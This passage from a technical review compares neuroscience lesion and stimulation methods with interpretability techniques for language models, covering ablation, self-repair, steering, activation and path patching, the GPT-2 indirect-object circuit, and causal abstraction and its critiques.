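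Localizers seem to do better on narrower questions about language. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues located the units most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, the same units responded across different sentences, and the models' performance depended on them. Different kinds of agreement, including subject-verb agreement, shared units.

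### Damaged models and stroke patients

A lesion study can examine what kinds of errors occur as well as how many. People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, make characteristic mistakes. One person calls a sheep a "goat", another says "sheeb", and a third can't find the word. Two studies from 2026 compared such mistakes with those of damaged models and reached quite different conclusions.

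In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) started with a database of 410 stroke patients and excluded those without transcribed errors or adequate brain data. This left 214 patients for a picture-naming test and 184 for sentence completion. They trained a regression to predict the amount of damage to each of 24 brain regions from a patient's mix of errors. The regression worked moderately well, explaining at most 26% of the variation in damage to any region.

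Next they disturbed one layer at a time in a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters and gave it the same tests. They fed its errors into the regression to get an imaginary brain lesion, then compared this lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. In 67% of naming conditions and 68% of sentence-completion conditions, the match was better than with five random patients. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

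The comparison has a serious problem. The regression has learned which errors go with which damage, so it should predict realistic damage from any realistic mix of errors, including one typed in by hand. Beating random patients may therefore show little more than that the model's errors fell within the human range. Fridriksson and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own finding that errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain pathways, noting that the regression may have learned this pattern from the patients. Two of them also have ownership interests in companies with patents on the method.

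Roll and colleagues compared the symptoms of lesioned models and patients directly, without brain data. They lesioned five small models from three families, targeting one weight matrix in one layer at a time. Of the seven kinds of matrix, three compute attention's queries, keys and values, one writes attention's result back to the stream, and three belong to the MLP layer. They set 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the matrix's weights to zero, with 0% as the intact baseline. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked 112,426 model outputs for 21 symptoms from a clinical test adapted to text. It also checked 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from patients and healthy speakers, for the same symptoms.

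All the symptoms appeared in the models, but at very different rates than in the human texts. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of human texts and 14.4% of model outputs, and trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of human texts and 0.3% of model outputs. Getting stuck in repetition was more common in the models, occurring in 43.4% of their outputs compared with 10.9% of human texts. Symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set that clinicians had labelled by hand, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

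| | Fridriksson and colleagues | Roll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One, with 13 billion parameters | Five, with about 1 billion each |
| Damage | Random noise on some of a layer's weights | Some or all of one weight matrix set to zero |
| Human data | 214 and 184 stroke patients | 5,000 texts from people with aphasia, 1,000 from controls |
| Comparison | Brain lesions predicted from six error types | Rates and combinations of symptoms |
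| Result | Better than chance in about two-thirds of conditions | Some resemblance, outweighed by the differences |
| Early layers | Fairly robust | The most necessary |

The disagreement about early layers may come from differences in how the models were damaged. Fridriksson and colleagues replaced each chosen weight w by w(1 + ε), where ε is random with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The expected square of the new weight is w²(1 + σ²), so at σ = 1.9, a level they used, it is 4.6 times the original. This noise makes a layer's output larger as well as less accurate, while zeroing weights makes it smaller. This difference would also explain how disturbing a single layer could disrupt a model with 13 billion parameters, when Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms after ablating single layers of a model with 7 billion.

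Roll and colleagues ran the stricter test, and their conclusion is more convincing. They compared how often each symptom occurs, whereas Fridriksson and colleagues discarded conditions in which the model made almost no errors, stopped answering or made nearly all its errors of one type. One weakness in Roll's figures is that the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition, but the contrast between attention and MLP damage remained when the researchers suppressed repetition. MLP damage led to vaguer, more formulaic text that drifted off the topic, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the form of words.

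### Zero, mean or resampled

Removing a unit from a computation means replacing its activation with another number. The usual choices are zero, the unit's average activation over many inputs, and its activation on a randomly chosen input (resampled ablation). These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same unit.

Suppose a unit outputs 12 when the subject is plural and 8 when it is singular, and a later layer subtracts 10, leaving +2 for plural and −2 for singular. If we set the unit to zero on a plural sentence, the result is −10, five times the normal value for a singular subject. The model may well break down, but we learn little from that about how it handles plurals. Setting the unit to its mean of 10 gives 0, which favors neither plural nor singular. Resampling gives +2 or −2, depending on the sentence we draw.

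Zero is therefore often far outside the range that the rest of the model received in training, which researchers call the off-distribution problem. For Yavuz's 12 neurons, zero was about 21 typical deviations from the usual value. This fits his finding that zeroing them did harm, while swapping in their values from other questions made almost no difference.

Setting a unit to its mean keeps it closer to normal, but the mean may be a value that never occurs. If a unit is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest, its mean of 5 is unlike either. This can also happen with several units at once. If they represent the seven days of the week as points on a loop, the average of those points is the centre of the loop, which doesn't represent any day.

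Resampling always gives a unit a value that it takes on another prompt. The combination of values across units can still be unnatural, since one unit may now signal a singular subject while its neighbours signal a plural. Resampling also adds wrong information while removing the right information. A single draw can be misleading, so researchers average over many. When they choose the other prompt deliberately rather than at random, the method becomes activation patching.

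Roll and colleagues repeated their lesions with weights set to their mean instead of zero and found similar symptoms, so zeroing is unlikely to explain their main result. They describe a lesion as a controlled stress test of the model, which is a sensible way to interpret any ablation.

### When another part takes over

A lesion can also understate what a component does, because other components may compensate after it is ablated. This is called self-repair. Suppose a model's logit difference, its score for the right next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one, is 5. Head A contributes 3, head B contributes nothing, and everything else contributes 2. When we remove A, its output is missing from the residual stream, and B, which sits in a later layer, now contributes 2. The logit difference therefore falls to 4 instead of 2.

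| Intervention | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Remove A | 4 | 1 |
| Remove B | 5 | 0 |
| Remove both | 2 | 3 |
| Remove A, hold B at its usual output | 2 | 3 |

Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that A matters a little and B not at all. Removing both shows that A normally contributes 3. The drop of 1 from removing A alone still correctly measures how much worse the model does without A.

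Monkeys show a similar pattern. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques in animals, describes two brain areas that control rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Stimulating either one makes the eyes jump. Destroying either one causes only a brief deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

In a model, self-repair happens within a single pass and without learning, because only the later activations change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that the amount of self-repair varies from input to input, so a researcher can't correct for it by adding a constant.

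### Songbirds that recovered

Silencing a brain area can also cause the opposite error, making the area look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied zebra finches, which learn one courtship song and repeat it precisely. They injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into a small area called Nif in five birds. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their song was disordered and sounded like the babbling of a young bird. On its own, this result suggests that Nif helps to produce the song.

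In another five birds they destroyed Nif permanently. When these birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. The birds had not practised in the meantime, so they can't have relearned the song.

To explain the difference, the team recorded from HVC, an area that receives input from Nif and is thought to set the timing of the song. They managed to destroy Nif on one side of the brain while recording in four birds. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC by the third. HVC could produce the song without input from Nif, but not in the first hours after losing it. In a computer simulation, neurons that adjusted their own excitability after losing the input restored the activity in much the same way.

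According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the researchers found the same discrepancy by accident in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex had ruined the rats' timing. When an injection damaged one rat's cortex, the researchers destroyed the area completely, and ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly.

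Behavior can also recover without neural activity fully returning to its earlier state. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds. The birds' song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then recovered, although some HVC activity remained abnormal.

Ablating units in a model is always like silencing part of the finch's brain with muscimol, because later layers have no time to adjust to the missing input. The stroke comparison needs caution for this reason too, since the patients of Fridriksson and colleagues were in the chronic stage, when the brain has had time to adapt. Researchers could train the model further with the units still missing, but it might then relearn the task, which the finches did not need to do.

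Hu and colleagues compare the finches with self-repair and conclude that the effect of any intervention reflects both the target and how the rest of the system responds. An ablation can show that a component is causally relevant. They recommend finding its causal role by stating what operation it performs, predicting which later quantities should and should not change, and checking both predictions.

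### Steering as stimulation

Neuroscientists also drive cells with small currents or light and see what the animal does. The counterpart in a model is steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream h at chosen layers and positions:

h ← h + αv

The direction v might come from a sparse autoencoder feature or from the average difference between two sets of prompts. The scalar α sets the strength. If v has length 1, the matching lesion is h ← h − (h·v)v, which removes the stream's component along v.

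Testing one value of α reveals little, so a careful experimenter measures the effect at several values, which gives a dose-response curve. Suppose v seems to represent the sea, and a model normally mentions the sea in 2% of its answers. This rises to 5% at α = 2, 40% at α = 4 and 90% at α = 8, and at α = 16 the model writes nonsense. Suppose also that the stream never goes beyond 3 in this direction on ordinary text. The large effect at α = 8 then comes from a state that the model never reaches on such text, so the smaller effect at α = 2 is better evidence of what the direction normally does.

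Even a strong effect at a natural dose doesn't show what the direction normally does in the model. If v points the same way as the output weights for "Paris", adding it will raise the logit for "Paris" whether or not the model ever writes to that direction when it answers questions about France. Similarly, stimulating a motor nerve moves the leg, but the decision to walk is made elsewhere. Stimulation can also disrupt a behaviour that doesn't need the stimulated part. Otchy and colleagues stimulated the rats' motor cortex with light, too weakly to cause any visible movement at rest, and this disrupted the lever presses that rats can still perform after losing the same area.

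Steering is therefore most useful when combined with recording and ablation. Few alternative explanations remain if a direction is active when the behaviour occurs, adding it within its natural range produces the behaviour, and removing it stops the behaviour.

### A theory of the brain, tested on Claude

Anthropic's researchers combined these methods to test whether an idea about human consciousness applies to language models. Global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) trace to the psychologist Bernard Baars, holds that the brain has many specialised processors working separately, and that we become aware of information when it enters a workspace they can all read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts breathing, which the brain controls without our noticing, with a shopping plan, which we can describe and reason about. If a language model has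 a similar workspace, disabling it should harm flexible reasoning but spare routine processing.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for the workspace among representations the model could put into words. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed the direction that most raises the model's tendency to produce that token now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has the same purpose as a localizer but picks out directions instead of units. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the stream.

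The researchers lesioned Claude Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active directions at each position across a band of layers. They spared the directions for words the model was about to output, to avoid simply blocking its answers. They then tested the model on 14 tasks. The lesion barely affected sentiment classification, grammar judgments, multiple-choice questions or extracting answers from a text. On translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and two-step reasoning questions, the model fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems suffered much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the written working held what the workspace would otherwise have held.

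This is a single dissociation, and differences in difficulty or in the kind of answer required could also explain it. Most of the spared tasks let the model choose from given options or copy from a text, while most of the impaired ones require it to produce something new. A more targeted experiment avoids this problem by keeping the passage the same. The researchers gave the model a text in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the text. The results were similar across eight passages, so the model uses the workspace to reason about the language but not to write in it.

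They tested unspoken reasoning in the same way. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the intermediate step "spider", which did appear in the model's middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5.

The stimulation experiments include a good control for dose. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the workspace, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each to try to change which item the model had thought of. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part. Because the doses were equal, the strength of the push can't explain the difference.

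Another experiment measured a dose-response curve inside the model. The neuronal version of the theory predicts that information enters the workspace abruptly, which is called ignition. The researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions and placed the blend in ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. In layers from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed.

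Dehaene and Naccache, who work on the neuronal version of the theory, call the finding a landmark because it provides a mechanistic, testable version of their hypothesis. They also examine where the model and the brain differ. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that the brain's workspace is supposed to broadcast through loops between areas, while a transformer passes information only forward through its layers. The researchers also did not find clearly separate processors competing to enter the workspace. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

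## Swapping activations to trace cause and effect

An ablation removes everything a component contributes, whether or not it is relevant to the question. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations also reflect that the text is in English and about a location, and erasing either of those could also prevent the correct answer. Activation patching is more selective because it takes the replacement activation from a slightly different prompt, which changes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

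To swap activations in an animal, a physiologist would have to record the exact state of a group of cells while the animal looks at one picture, then show it another picture and force the same cells back into the recorded state at the right moment, without disturbing anything else. Drugs, electrodes and light raise or lower activity, but they don't fully reproduce the cells' activity from an earlier trial. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, adopt a definition on which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all other variables stay fixed. Researchers can easily hold the other variables fixed in a model, which is nearly impossible in a brain.

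### Running the swap

The procedure needs a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt, which is the clean prompt changed just enough to make the right answer different. Researchers often call the counterfactual prompt "corrupted".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", save every activation, and record the logit difference, here the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris".
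2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", and record the same logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved in step 1. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the logit difference once more, then repeat step 3 for the next component.

Suppose the clean run scores 4, the corrupted run −2, and the patched run 2.5. The share of the gap that the component restores is

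(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%

The choice of counterfactual prompt determines what the experiment can find. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version of the prompt to find where the model represents the language, and a pair of prompts ending in "in the city of" and "in the country of" to find what determines which fact it recalls. A component that has the same activations on both prompts will score zero, however much the model depends on it. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal the components that make the model answer with a country.

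The logit difference is a convenient measure because each component adds to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the score. Equal changes in the logit difference can change the probability by very different amounts. If a model is choosing between two words, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the right word from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two percentage points. But the logit difference can be misleading. In the example above, a patch that broke the model, leaving it with no preference between Rome and Paris, would move the score from −2 to 0 and appear to restore 33% of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the two answers separately.

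*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and the way the prompt is corrupted can change the conclusions drawn about the same model. Some early experiments corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its words. Swapping in another real word is safer, since noise can give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

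### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The swap can go in either direction. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it. If noising the same component lowers the clean score from 4 to 1, the model loses 50% of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, even though denoising restored 75% of it.

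Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show how far the results can diverge. In each circuit, components A and B feed into C, which produces the answer.

| Circuit | Denoising one component at a time | Noising one component at a time |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Only C restores the answer | A, B and C each break it |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C each restore it | Only C breaks it |

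A researcher who swapped activations in only one direction could miss two of the three components. The circuit that needs either A or B also resembles self-repair, where a backup takes over from an ablated part.

"Sufficient" is also easy to misread. In another of their examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean activation already reflects the head's output, but the neuron can't recognise the phrase without the head.

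*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) expresses the difference between patching and ablation mathematically. Suppose a component has activation a(x) on prompt x, and its effect on the output is b·a(x). Patching from prompt A into prompt B changes the output by b[a(A) − a(B)], while ablating the component on prompt B changes it by b·a(B). The size of one change does not limit the size of the other. With b = 1 and activations of 5 on A and 4.9 on B, patching changes the output by 0.1 and ablation changes it by 4.9. Yavuz's 12 neurons, which have large but steady activations, fit this pattern.

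As with resampled ablation, the new activation may be inconsistent with the other activations in the run. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats patching as one of several kinds of evidence. The case for a circuit is strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and all these results hold on examples the researchers did not use to find the circuit.

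### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method older than language models, divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias in language models, treating the models' internal components as mediators.

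Let Y(x, z) be the model's score when the prompt is x and the mediator has the value z. Write z(x) for the value the mediator takes by itself on prompt x. For a change from the corrupted prompt x to the clean prompt x′:

Total effect = Y(x′, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x))

Natural direct effect = Y(x′, z(x)) − Y(x, z(x))

Natural indirect effect = Y(x, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x))

The direct effect is the change in output when the prompt changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the prompt stays the same and only the mediator changes, as in denoising. With the numbers above, the total effect is 4 − (−2) = 6, the indirect effect is 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5, and the direct effect is 1 − (−2) = 3.

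The direct and indirect effects add up to 7.5 rather than 6 because the component interacts with the rest of the model. Noising measures the total effect minus the direct effect, which is 3 here, while the indirect effect is 4.5. The two would be equal if the component added the same amount whatever the other components were doing, so the gap shows that its influence depends on them.

In the gender-bias study, the researchers expressed the indirect effect as a ratio. They left a sentence unchanged but set the mediator to the value it would take if the sentence specified a gender, then divided the resulting bias measure by the original one and subtracted 1. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes how this identifies the attention heads most responsible for the bias.

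### Patching a single connection

Patching a head changes the input to every later layer, so it can't show which later component used the change. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference directly and also supplies information that lets head B add 1 more. Replacing A's output with its corrupted value lowers the logit difference by 3. The drop would be the same if A contributed all 3 through B.

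Path patching separates these cases by changing what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. In the example, patching only the path from A to the output lowers the score by 2, and patching only the path from A to B lowers it by 1. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique in this form for language models. To test the path from a head h to a receiver r:

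1. Run the model on the original prompt x and on a new prompt x′, and save the activations from both.
2. Run x again with h set to its value on x′ and every other head frozen at its value on x. Record what r would now compute.
3. Run x a final time, changing only r to the recorded value, and let everything after r respond.

If r̃ is the value recorded in step 2, the effect of the path is

E(h → r) = Y(x) − Y(x; r ← r̃)

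Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them, but Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute, so their "direct" path can still run through an MLP. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed path patching into a formal way to state and test claims about where in a network a behaviour arises. *The Same But Different* (2024) notes that path patching on its own identifies only which heads are important, not what they do.

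### How GPT-2 picks Mary

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. The team wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

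They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For each sentence they also made a counterpart with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name appears twice in the counterpart, so nothing favours one answer.

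The team worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct path from each of the model's 144 heads to the logits. Three heads in the last few layers strongly raised the logit difference. At the final word, "to", these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check that the heads copy what they attend to, the team took the vectors for various names and computed what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three heads name-mover heads.

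Next they looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary" rather than "John". A head's query helps determine which tokens it attends to, so they patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found four heads that mattered. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so these inhibition heads normally suppress attention to the repeated name.

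The inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so the team patched the paths into the values they read there and found two kinds of head. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. Induction heads attend to the word just after the first "John", using information from earlier heads that record which word came before each position. Both kinds provide the information that the name has already appeared, and where.

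| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at each position which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| Inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
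| Backup name-mover | 8 | Copy the name when the main name movers are missing |

The inhibition heads might mark either the name "John" or the place where it first occurred. To separate the two, the team copied the heads' outputs from sentences in which the name, its position or both had changed. The resulting logit difference roughly followed

2.31P + 0.99T

where P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to Mary's position, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, random or reversed. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than a drop in performance would be, because the researchers changed the content of a message between heads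 and got the opposite answer.

The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' activations with averages from the three-name sentences, the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, which is the measure of its faithfulness. Two negative name movers work against the right answer. The team speculates that they may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Ablating the three main name movers lowered the logit difference by a surprisingly small 5%, because the backup name movers compensated.

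Completeness was harder to achieve. To test it, the team removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the two scores, which should match if the circuit includes everything relevant. The scores differed little for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the original score. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the team could not interpret most of these sets. They also left the MLP layers intact throughout. Removing all MLPs after the first stops the model from doing the task, so the 87% depends on parts the circuit doesn't explain.

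The account holds that the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, so it predicts that mentioning Mary twice should confuse the model. When the researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which looks for signs in GPT-2's activations that it is about to get the name wrong.

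### Writing the hypothesis as an algorithm

Wang and colleagues informally compared their attention heads with a three-step procedure. Causal abstraction, a theory of what it takes for a network to carry out a given algorithm, makes the comparison exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the theory with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

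One possible algorithm computes S₁, whether the first pair matches, and S₂, whether the second pair matches, and answers "yes" if S₁ and S₂ are equal. A network could get every answer right without computing either of them. To find out whether it does, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached:

1. Take a base input, such as A A B B. Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
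2. Take a source input, such as C D E F. Neither pair matches, so the answer is again "yes".
3. In the algorithm, run the base input but give S₁ its value from the source. Now S₁ is false and S₂ is true, so the answer becomes "no".
4. In the network, copy across the activations that supposedly represent S₁, and see whether its answer also becomes "no".

Both inputs normally produce "yes", so a "no" after the swap would be hard to explain as a copied answer. If the swapped activations held both comparisons, or the final answer, the network would still output "yes". Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no task.

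The general condition is

τ(Run(network after intervention i)) = Run(algorithm after intervention ω(i))

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions in the same way. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this equation alone doesn't reveal where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction adds that information by assigning each variable its own block of the network, with a leftover block for everything the algorithm ignores.

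Geiger and colleagues describe a small handmade network that meets this condition. Its first layer contains the neurons max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If x₁ and x₂ are equal, both neurons output 0, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. The two neurons therefore represent S₁ together, though neither does alone.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use causal abstraction to describe activation patching, path patching, mediation analysis, steering and several other methods in the same terms. Causal abstraction also makes partial failures easier to examine. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the proposed algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right on most inputs and useless on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs into groups and looks for groups on which the algorithm fits almost perfectly. A researcher still has to propose the algorithm,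 and researchers have mostly applied the method to algorithms with a single intermediate variable.

### Learning where a variable is represented

Trained networks are rarely organized as neatly as the handmade one. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network that had learned the same-or-different task, researchers could not find S₁ and S₂ in separate sets of neurons. After rotating the activation space, the researchers found each variable along directions that involved many neurons.

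Distributed alignment search finds the rotation automatically. For a variable that lies along one direction v of length 1, an interchange intervention replaces the base activation h_b with

h = h_b + [(h_s − h_b)·v]v

where h_s is the source activation. This copies the source's position along v and leaves all other directions alone. With h_b = (1, 1), h_s = (3, 5) and v = (1, 1)/√2, the result is (4, 4). The sum of the coordinates now matches the source, and the difference between them still matches the base.

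The search starts with an arbitrary v. It intervenes many times, compares the network's outputs with those the algorithm predicts, and adjusts v by gradient descent to reduce the disagreement. The network's weights stay fixed. For variables that need several dimensions, the method learns a rotation of the whole space and swaps several of the rotated coordinates. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs of inputs not used in the search.

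This is far more powerful than trying neurons one at a time, but it can also mislead, because training optimises the alignment to make the hypothesis look right.

### An alignment for any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly restrictive kind of alignment. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one, and some researchers have found features that networks represent in curved or otherwise non-linear ways. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it.

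The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so each layer's activations identify the input. An unrestricted alignment can then work like a huge lookup table. It identifies the base and source inputs from their activations, then maps them to an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. The proof also assumes that every answer is reachable from each layer and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables, but it doesn't require the network to use those variables.

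Experiments support this. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the Mary-and-John task, using an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, yet a flexible non-linear alignment reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights. On the same-or-different task, a flexible alignment reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. The original work had found that linear alignments became much less accurate in the third layer, but this drop disappeared with a flexible alignment.

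One reply is to allow only linear alignments. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of these alignments rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope if the method detects real structure. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction appealing but can't justify it formally, and the linear alignment sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. Restricting the alignment also means assuming how the network represents information, which is part of what researchers want to discover.

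Geiger and colleagues reply differently, comparing the theorem with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. They accept that a network implements a great many algorithms in a minimal sense, since each alignment gives the researcher real control over the network's output. But they deny that every such description is an explanation, because a good explanation should predict what the network does in new circumstances. For example, if a child has learned to compare relations between shapes and faces, we expect her to manage shapes and arrows too. They cite work in which variables located with linear alignments helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

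The critics' own results give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues trained the alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees that an alignment exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. In practice, the objection refutes the claim that high accuracy with a flexible alignment shows how a network works. It is much weaker against a simple alignment that still predicts the network's behaviour on different kinds of input.

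### When a linear alignment misleads

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows, however, that even simple linear alignments can find variables that a model doesn't use. It describes a hypothetical language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it affects nothing. A separate direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

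Suppose the gender neuron is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the number direction is −0.5 for both, with positive values producing a plural verb. The activations are then (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). An interchange intervention along v = (1, 1)/√2, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are" instead of "is". The verb changes because the swap connected a direction that records gender to one that controls number, but the result could be mistaken for evidence that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

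Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in a real model, Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron. Rotations alone had some effect, but a reliable effect required a slightly more flexible alignment, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. This case is harmless because nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender, but researchers had taken their other case seriously. When adding 27 and 64, a model might use a variable for carrying the one. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible alignment controlled the answer with high accuracy.

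The team used two checks to show that the model wasn't using the variable. First, they moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane the alignment had found and recorded the output at each. When they did this for subject-verb agreement in number, a genuine feature, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. For the carry, the prompts separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other, so a prompt's normal position did not affect its answer. Second, they ablated the plane, and the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after removing random planes. They acknowledge that other components could have compensated, so the ablation is strong evidence but not proof.

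Both alignments passed when tested on held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. The generalisation that Geiger and colleagues call for must therefore involve different kinds of input, not just more examples from the same templates.

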